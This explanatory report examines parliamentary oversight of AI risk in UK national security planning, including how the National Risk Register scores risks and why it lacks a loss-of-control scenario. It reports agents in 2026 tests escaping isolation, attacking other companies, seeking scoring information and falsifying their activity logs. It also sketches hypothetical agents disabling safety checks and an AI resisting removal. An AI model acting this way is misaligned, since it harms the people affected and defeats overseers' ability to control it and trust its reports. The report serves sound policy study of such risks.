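# Legislative oversight of AI risk in national security planning

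## How legislatures oversee national security planning for AI

Legislative oversight is how a legislature checks what the executive (the ministers, departments and agencies that run the state) plans and does. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* starts from a US congressional committee's 1993 definition of oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of the executive and of how public policy is carried out. Legislators hold hearings, ask questions, vote on budgets, demand reports and pass laws. They have less information than usual on national security, because much of what the executive knows is secret.

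National security planning covers preparation for emergencies and hostile acts such as pandemics, floods, terrorism, cyber attacks and war. Many governments keep a scored list of these dangers and now have to decide where artificial intelligence belongs on it. Legislators can check whether the list is right and whether anyone is acting on it. Both checks matter because a country can list the right danger and still be unprepared for it. The British government had planned for a pandemic before Covid-19, but it had based its scenario on influenza, as the Cabinet Office acknowledged in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

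### The planning cycle

Officials identify threats, score them, make a department responsible for each, prepare, and review the result. In *Implementing the framework on management of emerging critical risks*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, divides the work into seven steps, from spotting a new risk to carrying out recommendations. The British cycle is a useful example because the government publishes a good deal about how it works.

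British officials begin by consulting scientists, practitioners and experts across the UK and devolved governments. They then sort the risks they identify into two kinds, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs a sudden emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-lasting pressure that wears down the economy, security or way of life over years, and the guide's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. The government uses a different method to assess chronic risks and covers 26 of them in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). The distinction matters because the government promises that a named department will plan for every risk in its classified assessment, which is a list of acute risks. At this stage, a legislator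 can ask whether a danger is on the list and whether it is classed as acute or chronic.

Officials next score each acute risk. They write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event excluding highly unlikely extremes, and estimate its likelihood and impact. In Britain, the department responsible for preparing for the risk makes this first estimate, and panels of outside and government experts, each under an independent chair, then challenge it. The full results form a national risk assessment, the internal and often classified scoring of everything a government plans for. The public version is a national risk register. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* reports that publishing a register was exceptional in 2016 and is now common. Most legislators see only the register, and the British one leaves out some highly sensitive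 subjects, so they cannot always tell whether a missing risk was withheld or never assessed.

Someone also has to be responsible for each risk. When asked about this in the House of Commons in June 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Angela Eagle replied that the classified assessment gives lead departments clear accountability "across all risks" (Westminster Brief, *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). Another speaker, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience*, complained of responsibility "spread so thinly that no single Minister owns the problem". Both can be right, because each listed risk may have a lead department while nobody is responsible for risks that span several departments. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* describes that gap in Ireland, which also uses lead departments but has no standard procedure for risks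 that cut across them. A US official told the OECD's researchers that leaders may resist new responsibilities that come without money. AI affects defence, policing, science, health and infrastructure, so it is an obvious candidate for this kind of neglect.

Preparation means plans, stockpiles, trained responders and exercises. Review means watching for change and revising the list. Ireland updates its assessment every year, a South Korean selection committee meets twice a year, and in the United States the timing varies from one assessment to the next. Legislatures usually have the most material to examine at this stage. Defence Online (2026) reported that in July 2026 a British minister delivered an Annual Resilience Statement to Parliament as the government published its updated register. Days earlier, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee had held its nineteenth evidence session.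 The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) lists the witnesses as a former security minister, a former deputy national security adviser and a former ministerial chief of staff. Former officials can speak more freely, but they are poor sources on what the current assessment contains.

The OECD found a weak link between listing a danger and acting on it in all four countries it studied, Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States. Its wider survey of progress found that the pandemic exposed a failure to use risk analysis in spending decisions, and that bodies able to hold officials to account for their handling of risk are scarce and generally weak. A legislature that checks only which dangers are listed will therefore miss much of what goes wrong.

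### The tools and their limits

Inquiries are the most visible tool. A select committee, a group of legislators appointed to examine a subject or department, chooses a topic, calls witnesses, asks for papers and publishes its findings. Some committees can also draft laws, but many can only investigate and report, and the government can reject their recommendations. A power of summons does not guarantee that a committee will get the information it seeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Oversight Manual, and More from CRS* quotes the manual's warning that an agency or company under investigation may refuse to hand over information, commonly by arguing that a particular law forbids disclosure.

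Committees lack the staff to audit technical work themselves. In the United States, they can rely on the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the office examined 17 assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure and concluded that the Department of Homeland Security needed to improve the guidance used to prepare them.

Written questions are quick, take little effort, and put a minister on record. On 20 February 2026 a member of the House of Commons asked whether the next risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Five days later the security minister, Dan Jarvis, answered that the government keeps all risks under review and that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not say whether the scenarios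 would be included, and members cannot use a written question to compel a direct answer. Written questions work better for establishing plain facts. The OECD's account of Britain's Central AI Risk Function, a unit in the science ministry that has kept an internal register of AI risks since 2023, relies on a minister's written answer from 2024. Parliament learned that this register existed but did not get to read it.

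A reporting requirement is a legal duty on an executive body to give the legislature a report on a set subject by a set date. It can make the government gather new information, whereas a question asks for what the government already knows. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) describes how the first Congresses used reporting requirements, special investigations and control of spending. Congress now writes many reporting requirements into the National Defense Authorization Act, its yearly defence policy law. However, the officials under scrutiny write the reports, and they can deliver them late, keep them general or classify the parts that matter. A ministerial promise to report is weaker still, because the law doesn't require the minister to keep it. For example, Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy created a dedicated minister who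 would report regularly to Parliament.

A legislature's strongest power is its control of public money, because it can refuse funds or attach conditions to them. This power works poorly when the budget does not follow the risk assessment, because legislators then cannot tell which spending addresses a given risk. It also does not extend to the budgets of private companies, which fund most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

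A statute can create a body, impose a duty or forbid an activity, and it stays in force when ministers change. But passing a law does not settle much by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) makes the general point that Congress's work continues after it legislates, because someone must find out whether the law is working. In Britain, for example, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make AI safety regulations, chiefly against illegal AI-generated content. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), they had not used that power by October.

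How much a legislature can do with its other oversight tools depends on its access to secret material. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies democratic control of armed forces and intelligence services, states in *Vetting of the Members of Parliament* that a security committee's effectiveness depends on its ability to see the relevant classified information. Some legislatures have a committee for intelligence alone, and others give one committee the whole security sector. A cleared committee, whose members may see classified material, can test the government's scores rather than trust them, but it often cannot explain its concerns in public. Elsewhere, DCAF warns that oversight "with blind spots" may do more harm than none, because the public assumes that somebody is watching everything.

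Legislators with security clearance may still not understand the material they are allowed to see. The handbook for parliamentarians from the Inter-Parliamentary Union and DCAF cites technical complexity, along with secrecy, as a reason members struggle without independent research and expertise. In DCAF's view, legal authority and resources matter, as does members' willingness to use them against resistance. AI adds a further difficulty because much of the best evidence is in company records, and a security clearance does not give members access to those records.

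### The AI risks a planner meets

Misuse is the AI risk that fits most easily into existing plans. Hostile states and criminals can use AI to mount cyber attacks faster and at larger scale, and Rough adds that it could help malicious actors develop weapons, including an engineered virus. Planners already list cyber attacks and terrorism as risks, each with an owner and a response plan. AI changes how likely or severe those events are, and a committee can ask the existing owner whether the risk score has changed.

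Loss of control is harder to fit into national security planning. It occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This can happen without a hostile actor, so intelligence about enemies gives little warning. There are also few past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) judge that the conditions that could trigger the most catastrophic cases remain poorly understood. They still consider the possible consequences reason enough to assess such cases in advance.

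An incident in July 2026 gave planners a concrete case to study. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information on how the test was scored, more than the answers themselves. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also falsified parts of their own activity records on a small scale.

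Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Meta did too, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), as did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In response to the summer's events, the British government announced a capability to handle incidents involving AI agents.

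How METR learned this matters to overseers nearly as much as what it found. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. There was so much material that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR was satisfied with its access and reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. But OpenAI granted that access voluntarily, so a legislature that wants similar access after the next incident needs either a willing company or a law that requires it.

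Dependence on foreign suppliers builds up less noticeably. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), most developers of the strongest models are in the United States and China, and other states have to govern systems built by companies they can neither license nor tax. This dependence is a chronic risk. It could lead to an acute one if a supplier suddenly withdrew a service, or its home government restricted it, after hospitals and ministries had come to rely on it. Under British rules, the owner of each acute risk is now asked to show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it. A parliamentary committee outside the supplier's country can invite the company to testify but has little power over it if it declines.

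Finally, the state can harm people or weaken itself through its own use of AI. A system trained on unrepresentative data may give worse results for some groups, and an opaque one makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a decision. Ireland's cyber security agency, the NCSC, has assessed the dangers of AI in public bodies separately in its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026). The ordinary tools of oversight ought to work best here, because the system, the budget and the responsible official all belong to the government. But a department may be judging the safety of a tool it has already decided to buy.

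### Which countries have institutions for this

Two comparative studies from 2026 map the institutions that governments have built for AI. They count laws, powers and bodies but don't measure how well oversight works, and neither assesses legislative scrutiny specifically. Schwab and colleagues leave out defence and national security, where exemptions are common and many instruments are unpublished. Qiao and colleagues leave out military uses.

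Qiao and colleagues looked at public information on 24 countries. More than half had reasonably stable arrangements for coordinating agencies and for dedicated regulators, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The reporting figure matters more to a legislature, because legislators will struggle to ask about incidents that nobody had to report.

Schwab and colleagues searched the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which excludes the United States. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law. Only the European Union had binding rules in all four areas. Britain and Australia had provisions in each,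 though many were confined to particular sectors, and Canada had none on reporting serious incidents. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had power to act on what they found. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 to test frontier models, is one that lacks a regulator's powers. It recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own test runs.

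## The UK National Risk Register and its treatment of AI

The 2026 edition of the British government's National Risk Register covers 95 acute risks, and an AI system escaping its operators' control does not appear to be one of them. The government instead treats AI as a chronic risk, which it describes but does not score, and as something that makes other dangers worse, above all cyber attacks.

### From classified assessment to public register

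The British register is based on the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK has published a register since 2008, but the government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to follow the assessment's structure, content and method. Officials gathered 25,000 pieces of data for that assessment, which they finished in autumn 2022. In a few cases, they left highly sensitive information out of the register for security or commercial reasons.

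Parliament had some influence on the method. Before the 2023 edition, the government carried out its most substantial review of the assessment since the process began, drawing on outside challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering and a special House of Lords inquiry into risk assessment and planning. Legislators can therefore help improve the method without seeing the results. By contrast, local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, use the classified assessment in their work.

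Officials consult experts on which dangers to include in the register, and a risk qualifies if it would have a substantial national impact on safety, security or critical systems. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials choose a representative set of risks rather than trying to list every possible danger. They plan for the consequences that many of those dangers share, such as mass casualties or the loss of an essential service. The aim is for the plans to work whatever the cause.

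Each reasonable worst-case scenario needs enough detail for officials to score it. In the 2026 edition, the pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, and the river flooding scenario assumes a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Neither scenario is a forecast, and internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) states that a scenario set in one place does not rule out a similar event elsewhere, where the likelihood or impact may differ.

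Expert panels challenge the risk assessments that departments have already submitted. They fill in missing information, point out uncertainty, help settle inconsistencies in the impact scores and identify long-term trends relevant to the risk. An outside expert can suggest a new risk while officials are compiling the list, but the panels will have no scenario to review unless a department takes it on.

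### How officials score likelihood and impact

Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because hostile threats can change more quickly. The impact score reflects how much harm the scenario would do. The table shows the likelihood bands and impact levels, with two of the indicators officials use to judge impact.

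| Score | Likelihood | Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is roughly five times higher than the one below it. The government says the top band starts at only 25 per cent because every event in the assessment is relatively unlikely. Scores for the two time periods are not directly comparable, because a 10 per cent chance of a cyber attack within two years is a higher yearly risk than a 10 per cent chance of a flood within five.

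Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three judgements into one percentage. They describe the result in the standard terms used by British intelligence analysts, so a chance of 5 to 25 per cent is "highly unlikely".

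Officials score impact on seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They rate each from 0 to 5 and combine the ratings into an overall score, so a scenario can score highly because of economic damage or lost services even if few people die. Officials also rate their confidence in the scores, and the register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from each risk's position on a chart.

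The public version gives less detail about the most sensitive risks. Officials group similar ones and plot only the average of their scores. Cyber attacks on infrastructure form one such group, which makes it hard for a parliamentary committee to track the effect of AI on any one of them. If officials decided that AI had made an attack on the electricity network more likely, the public chart would change only if the group's average moved.

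### AI as a chronic risk, 2023 to 2025

The August 2023 edition of the National Risk Register added AI to the government's chronic risks, but also removed chronic risks from the scored list. Ministers wanted the list to cover events that emergency planners might have to respond to, and promised a separate process for long-term dangers. In the foreword, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, included AI among the technologies that bring opportunities but also "a number of risks".

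Officials previously scored chronic risks with the ordinary method. Under guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, departments described the worst case for a chronic risk, such as modern slavery, as an increase or decrease in the problem over a set period. The government has since concluded that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic risks that last for years.

The next edition, in January 2025, had little more on AI. One short passage described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute risks" and gave two examples: more misinformation, and a less competitive economy if the country handled AI badly. A table of 26 chronic risks included the "use and capability" of AI, but the analysis behind the table was still classified. Officials listed eleven changes to the scored risks since 2023, including new scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport,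 but none concerned AI. For almost two years, Parliament knew that government planners regarded AI as a long-term danger but could not read their assessment.

That changed in July 2025, when the UK Government published its *Chronic risks analysis*. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science had reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the 26 risks affect one another and the acute risks. They did not score any of the 26 for likelihood or impact. That is reasonable for something as broad as AI's effect on society, but without a score, a committee cannot compare AI with flooding or terrorism, or see whether officials have become more worried about it from one edition to the next.

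The AI entry is four pages long and focuses on frontier AI. Much of it concerns misuse. Criminals and hostile states could use AI for disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and the production of child sexual abuse material, or corrupt a system's training data. Openly available models could help less skilled attackers. The entry also covers biased decisions that harm vulnerable groups, and job losses, especially in repetitive finance and insurance work. If fewer people work, tax revenue could fall.

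Another concern is that frontier AI could further concentrate power in the few large technology companies that have the data and computing resources to dominate the market. Countries seeking economic and military advantage could also enter an AI arms race, which would make international agreement on controlling misuse harder. A diagram links AI to two groups of acute risks: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the second group, the concern is that someone could use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

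The entry does not mention loss of control, in which an AI system pursues an aim its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. It comes closest in its opening definition, which includes the possibility that progress in AI will outpace safety measures, but the later pages do not develop the point. The harms they describe all come from misuse, flawed data or AI's wider effects on work, markets and energy use.

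Parliament would also find it hard to use the entry to hold anyone to account. The entry names no department responsible for the risk as a whole. It lists examples of action, including the AI Security Institute's tests of advanced systems and a laboratory for AI security research, but according to a note on method, such examples "may not represent current government policy".

The analysis may also stay in place for years. The minister responsible, Pat McFadden, described it as a snapshot and planned a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. According to the AI entry, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would double at least twelve times in four years. Officials can revise the scored risks much sooner, because since 2025 they have done so whenever the evidence changes instead of waiting for a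 full reassessment.

### The February 2026 question and the second register

By early 2026, members of Parliament were asking directly about the gap. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, avoided the question of adding loss-of-control scenarios, but he said in a reply published by Parallel Parliament that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register. That register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss-of-control scenarios.

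So officials have identified such scenarios. Their register is presumably the one kept by the Central AI Risk Function. The public knows that it exists, which department holds it and roughly what it covers. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios, give any scores or name anyone responsible for acting on them. He also did not mention any parliamentary committee that could read the register.

His answer also left unclear whether the science department's scenarios feed into the National Security Risk Assessment. This matters because the government has committed to having a lead department plan for each risk in the national assessment. A scenario that appears only in the science department's register might therefore have no emergency plan, even if it is well researched.

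Jarvis's reply opened with wording the government had used before. In November 2024 Phil Brickell, a Labour member, asked whether ministers would let Parliament contribute to the national register and scrutinise it. The answer in the Cabinet Office's *National Security* (2024) began with almost the same two sentences, about an "ever-changing and growing set of risks" and keeping the scenarios under review. Standard wording is normal in written answers, but it gives members little idea whether anyone has considered the particular risk they raised.

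Members put two related questions to the science department on the same day in February 2026, and the minister Kanishka Narayan answered both on 5 March. One member asked for the department's assessment of whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. In the reply published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan described the AI Security Institute's work with companies and the national security community, and its aim to make the evaluation of AI risk more rigorous. He did not say whether the current modelling was adequate.

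The other question was how the department defines loss of control, and whether other departments share the definition. Parallel Parliament records Narayan's reply that AI models could behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways", and that many experts take seriously the possibility of this leading to a loss of control. If the Cabinet Office and the science department mean different things by the term, they cannot easily move a scenario from one register to the other.

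Uncertainty may explain some of the government's caution. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, policymakers have little certainty about how likely loss-of-control incidents are, when they might happen or what form they would take. But officials have already scored similarly uncertain risks for the national register, including a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen and a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to show a wide range around a score, which the method already allows.

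### The July 2026 edition

The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, making 95 in all, up from 89 in the previous edition. The government told Parliament in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026) that the register summarised all but the most sensitive, classified risks. Unlike a statement made in the chamber, a written statement gives members no opportunity to question the minister at the time.

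The UK Government's guide to the new edition describes seven new risks. Four concern digital systems: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure". The other three are interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the national gas network. Defence Online also counts seven new risks but includes a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide does not mention. The two sources may differ because they count linked scenarios differently.

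The new digital resilience failure scenario draws on the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. In the scenario, an outage could affect communications, emergency services, transport, border control and finance. Officials gave the scenario a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years and a significant impact, the fourth of five levels. Disruption to data infrastructure has the same scores.

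On the guide's chart, cyber attacks on infrastructure share a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over two years and a moderate impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same scores for each of the new attacks on data, water and police systems. These scores are probably averages for the group, so the three attacks may have different scores in the classified assessment.

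In the first scenario, attackers steal information from one or more data centres that several companies share, and restoring it could take years. In the second, malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery could take several months. An attack on the police would compromise investigations and reduce access to intelligence, with the worst effects lasting several days.

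The magazine gives the digital failure a likelihood of 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, but these ranges extend one level either side of the official scores and appear to show the uncertainty around them. It also presents a moderate impact as up to 200 deaths, although officials combine deaths with other indicators to reach that level.

The new guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, but also describes it as worsening acute ones. Attackers can use it to automate cyber attacks, which makes the attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The July statement to Parliament likewise focused on criminals using AI against the country. The Cabinet Office's progress report on resilience, published the same day, listed AI under longer-term challenges and mentioned jobs, public trust and deepfakes.

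None of these documents describes a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The 2025 edition had no AI entry among its scored risks, and none of the additions reported in 2026 is an AI entry. Jarvis had left open whether the register would include a loss-of-control scenario, and the public version does not. The government could have included one only in the classified assessment, but Jarvis gave no sign of that in February.

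AI can still affect the scores indirectly, because risk owners must take account of chronic risks. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told a member in March that the government also encourages policymakers to identify linked and compound risks at every update. Neither step does much to address loss of control, because that danger starts with the AI system itself and no listed risk is about that.

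The government could keep AI as a chronic risk and still list a serious loss of control as an acute one. It already treats climate change as chronic but scores floods and heatwaves as separate acute events, and it does the same with antimicrobial resistance and outbreaks of disease. The incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a distinct event with a beginning and an end, although it fell far short of a national emergency. METR published its investigation in August, too late for this edition, but officials can add a risk at any time.

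The best argument for leaving loss of control out of the register is that the government already plans for consequences that many emergencies share. If an AI system disabled hospital computers, staff would need the same backup systems as they would after a criminal attack or a faulty update. Those plans cover the damage, but the government would also have to stop the system causing it. It would need to know who could order a company to shut down a model, what to do if the company was abroad, and how to check that no copies were still running. A department responsible for the risk would have to work through those problems to plan for it.

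## Scoring an AI loss of control by the UK register's method

Officials could score an AI incident by the register's method today, but the result would depend on how they settled several questions that the method leaves open. The table gives illustrative scores for three events, since the government has published none: a break-in by AI agents that does little direct harm, a water system failure caused by an AI agent, and a lasting loss of control.

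| Event | Horizon | Likelihood score | Impact score | Main choice left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent break-in with little direct harm | Two or five years | 5 (above 25%) | 1 at most | Whether to score the mild event or a worse version of it |
| Agent-caused water failure | Two years if malicious, five if accidental | 3 (4% over two years) or 4 (10% over five) | 3 or 5 | Whether an agent's act can be malicious |
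| Lasting loss of control | Five years, though the harm may go on longer | 2 (0.5%), with a range from 1 to 3 | 5 | Whether the event has a clear beginning |

### Working through the events

In the break-in scenario, agents in a company's test reach the internet, enter another firm's servers and copy some files before engineers cut them off. This resembles the incident of July 2026, in which "several OpenAI agents escaped the test limits", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The likelihood is easy to score because several companies disclosed incidents like this in 2026 alone, so the chance of another within two years is well above 25 per cent. The impact is minor at most. The clean-up might cost a few million pounds, and officials mainly score harm done in Britain, so they might not score a break-in between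 two American companies.

An event this mild would probably fail the register's test of substantial national impact. Officials also score the worst plausible version of each risk, so they would have to imagine the same agents entering a hospital network or a water company. The more severe the scenario they chose, the lower its likelihood and the higher its impact would be. Either way, the register would leave out the mild event, even though a run of mild events is some of the best evidence of how likely a severe one is.

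For the water failure, suppose a company lets an AI agent adjust its pumps and chemical treatment. The agent switches off safety checks that slow its work, staff cannot override it in time, and several hundred thousand people lose drinking water for weeks, though nobody intended any harm. The closest entries in the 2026 register are an accidental failure of water infrastructure and a cyber attack on it. Both have a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent, though over different periods. The UK Government rates the impact of the accidental failure as catastrophic, the top level, while Infosecurity Magazine reports a moderate rating for the cyber attack. On the register's cost scale, that is the difference between tens of billions of pounds and hundreds of millions.

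People who lose their water for a month suffer much the same harm whatever the cause. The gap in scores probably exists because the cyber attack's public score is an average for all attacks on infrastructure. The Record described the same pattern in the 2023 register, where an attack on the electricity grid shared a moderate score with other cyber attacks, although a total failure of the grid was rated catastrophic. An official scoring the agent's failure should therefore start from the accidental entry, which reflects the effects of losing the water supply.

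The UK government placed accidental water failure at the lowest impact level on its 2025 chart. Eighteen months later, it had moved the risk to the highest level because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. Water supply is an old and well-understood system, so a first score for an AI event deserves much less confidence.

### Can an agent's act be malicious?

To choose between the two water entries, officials must decide whether an agent can act maliciously when no person intended harm. Two of the usual tests for malicious risks, capability and vulnerability, are fairly easy to apply to an agent. Testers can check whether a model is able to take over a control system, and a water company should know what permissions it has given the agent and whether staff can run the pumps by hand.

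Intent is harder to score. Officials could use the rate at which an agent disobeys instructions in tests, but that may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a real water company. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates whether anyone intended the harm from whether a human, an AI system or a combination of them caused it. Chin also avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no obvious one. The register divides risks into malicious and non-malicious, and neither category fits an agent that deliberately works around a safeguard while acting for a company that did not want it to.

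Classifying a danger as malicious or accidental can change its likelihood score, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and accidents over five. Suppose the chance of an agent-caused water failure is 4 per cent over two years. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 10 per cent. The same danger therefore scores 3 for likelihood if officials call it malicious and 4 if they call it an accident. If the two-year chance is 12 per cent, the five-year chance is about 27 per cent, and the danger scores 4 as a malicious risk and 5 as an accident.

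A two-year horizon suits a danger that changes quickly, as AI capabilities do. The longer horizon is also reasonable, because a department may need more than two years to require manual controls at every water company and check that they work. Officials would do better to choose the horizon by how fast a danger changes than by whether someone is to blame. Until they do, they could publish the likelihood over both periods, so that a parliamentary committee could at least compare an AI entry with floods as well as with cyber attacks.

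Some cases would still be mixed. A criminal might send an agent to steal customer records from a water company, and the agent might shut down the pumps without being told to. The attack is plainly malicious, but assessing the criminal's intent would do little to help estimate the chance of the shutdown.

### A loss of control that lasts

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) summarises a scenario from the research literature that could serve as the register's worst case. An AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. To make the loss of control last, this section also assumes that copies of the system keep running abroad and returning to British networks for a year or more.

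The impact score is the easy part, because months of disruption to hospitals and ports would probably cost tens of billions of pounds, which is enough for the maximum of 5. Officials take the duration of harm into account, but the cap means that a loss of control that lasted a decade would score the same as one that lasted a year.

The likelihood is much harder to score. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, an AI system actively evading human control will become a significant risk. It adds that the effects would depend on the system's powers and objectives, so assessors cannot settle the likelihood until they decide how much access the scenario gives the system. An illustrative estimate of 0.5 per cent over five years, with a range from 0.1 to 5 per cent, covers three of the register's five likelihood bands. The register can display a range that wide,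 but planners would learn more from the range than from the central estimate.

The register's way of measuring likelihood works for a sudden lockout but not for a gradual loss of control, which would have no clear beginning. Chin lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk, and Stix and colleagues warn that it may be hard to pinpoint when people lost control, especially in advance. If ministries came to depend on AI systems they could no longer correct, officials would struggle to say whether they had lost control yet.

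The register also leaves out highly unlikely worst cases, but concern about lasting loss of control rests largely on them, including human extinction. A departmental planner can prepare for a year of disrupted hospitals but can do very little about extinction once it is under way. Excluding such cases therefore makes sense for emergency planning, but less sense for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

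### What the bands hide

A chart of likelihood and impact scores can put risks in a misleading order. The next table uses invented figures to compare each event's scores on the register's scales with its expected loss, which is the chance of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause.

| Illustrative event | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of losing £500 million | 4 | 3 | £75 million |
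| 1% chance of losing £50 billion | 2 or 3 | 5 | £500 million |
| 0.1% chance of losing £5 trillion | 1 | 5 | £5 billion |

The 1 per cent event has nearly seven times the expected cost of the 15 per cent event, although a reader might reasonably judge them about equally serious because one scores higher on impact and the other on likelihood. The difference arises because each step up in likelihood multiplies the chance by about five, whereas each step up in economic impact multiplies the loss by about ten. The National Risk Register acknowledges that the scales are uneven and uses larger boxes towards the top of the chart, but a reader cannot work out the figures from the size of a box.

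Some readers multiply the two scores to rank risks, though the government doesn't do this in the register. The 15 per cent event would then score 12. The 1 per cent event is on the boundary between two bands, so it would score either 10 or 15, and which event ranked higher would depend on how officials rounded.

A single box also covers very different risks. An event with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 could have an expected cost of £5 million (5 per cent of £100 million) or close to £250 million (25 per cent of £1 billion). The problem is worst in the corner where a lasting loss of control would probably go, because the top impact level has no upper limit and the bottom likelihood band has no lower limit. For example, a disaster that costs £50 billion gets the same impact score as one that ends the British economy.

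Expected cost also has a serious weakness. If the chance of the £5 trillion loss is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the expected cost drops from £5 billion to £5 million, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell those two probabilities apart for an AI disaster. The register's bands hide the difference by grouping both probabilities together, but an exact figure would suggest knowledge that officials don't have. Officials would do better to publish the range and the assumptions behind each end, so that a committee can challenge the assumptions.

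### The 2025 loss-of-control taxonomy

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have made the most detailed attempt to sort loss-of-control scenarios by size. They began by noting that official definitions disagree. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment, refers to systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The July 2026 break-in could fit the European definition but would not fit the report's, because the companies regained control.

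The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four such definitions. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for them to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

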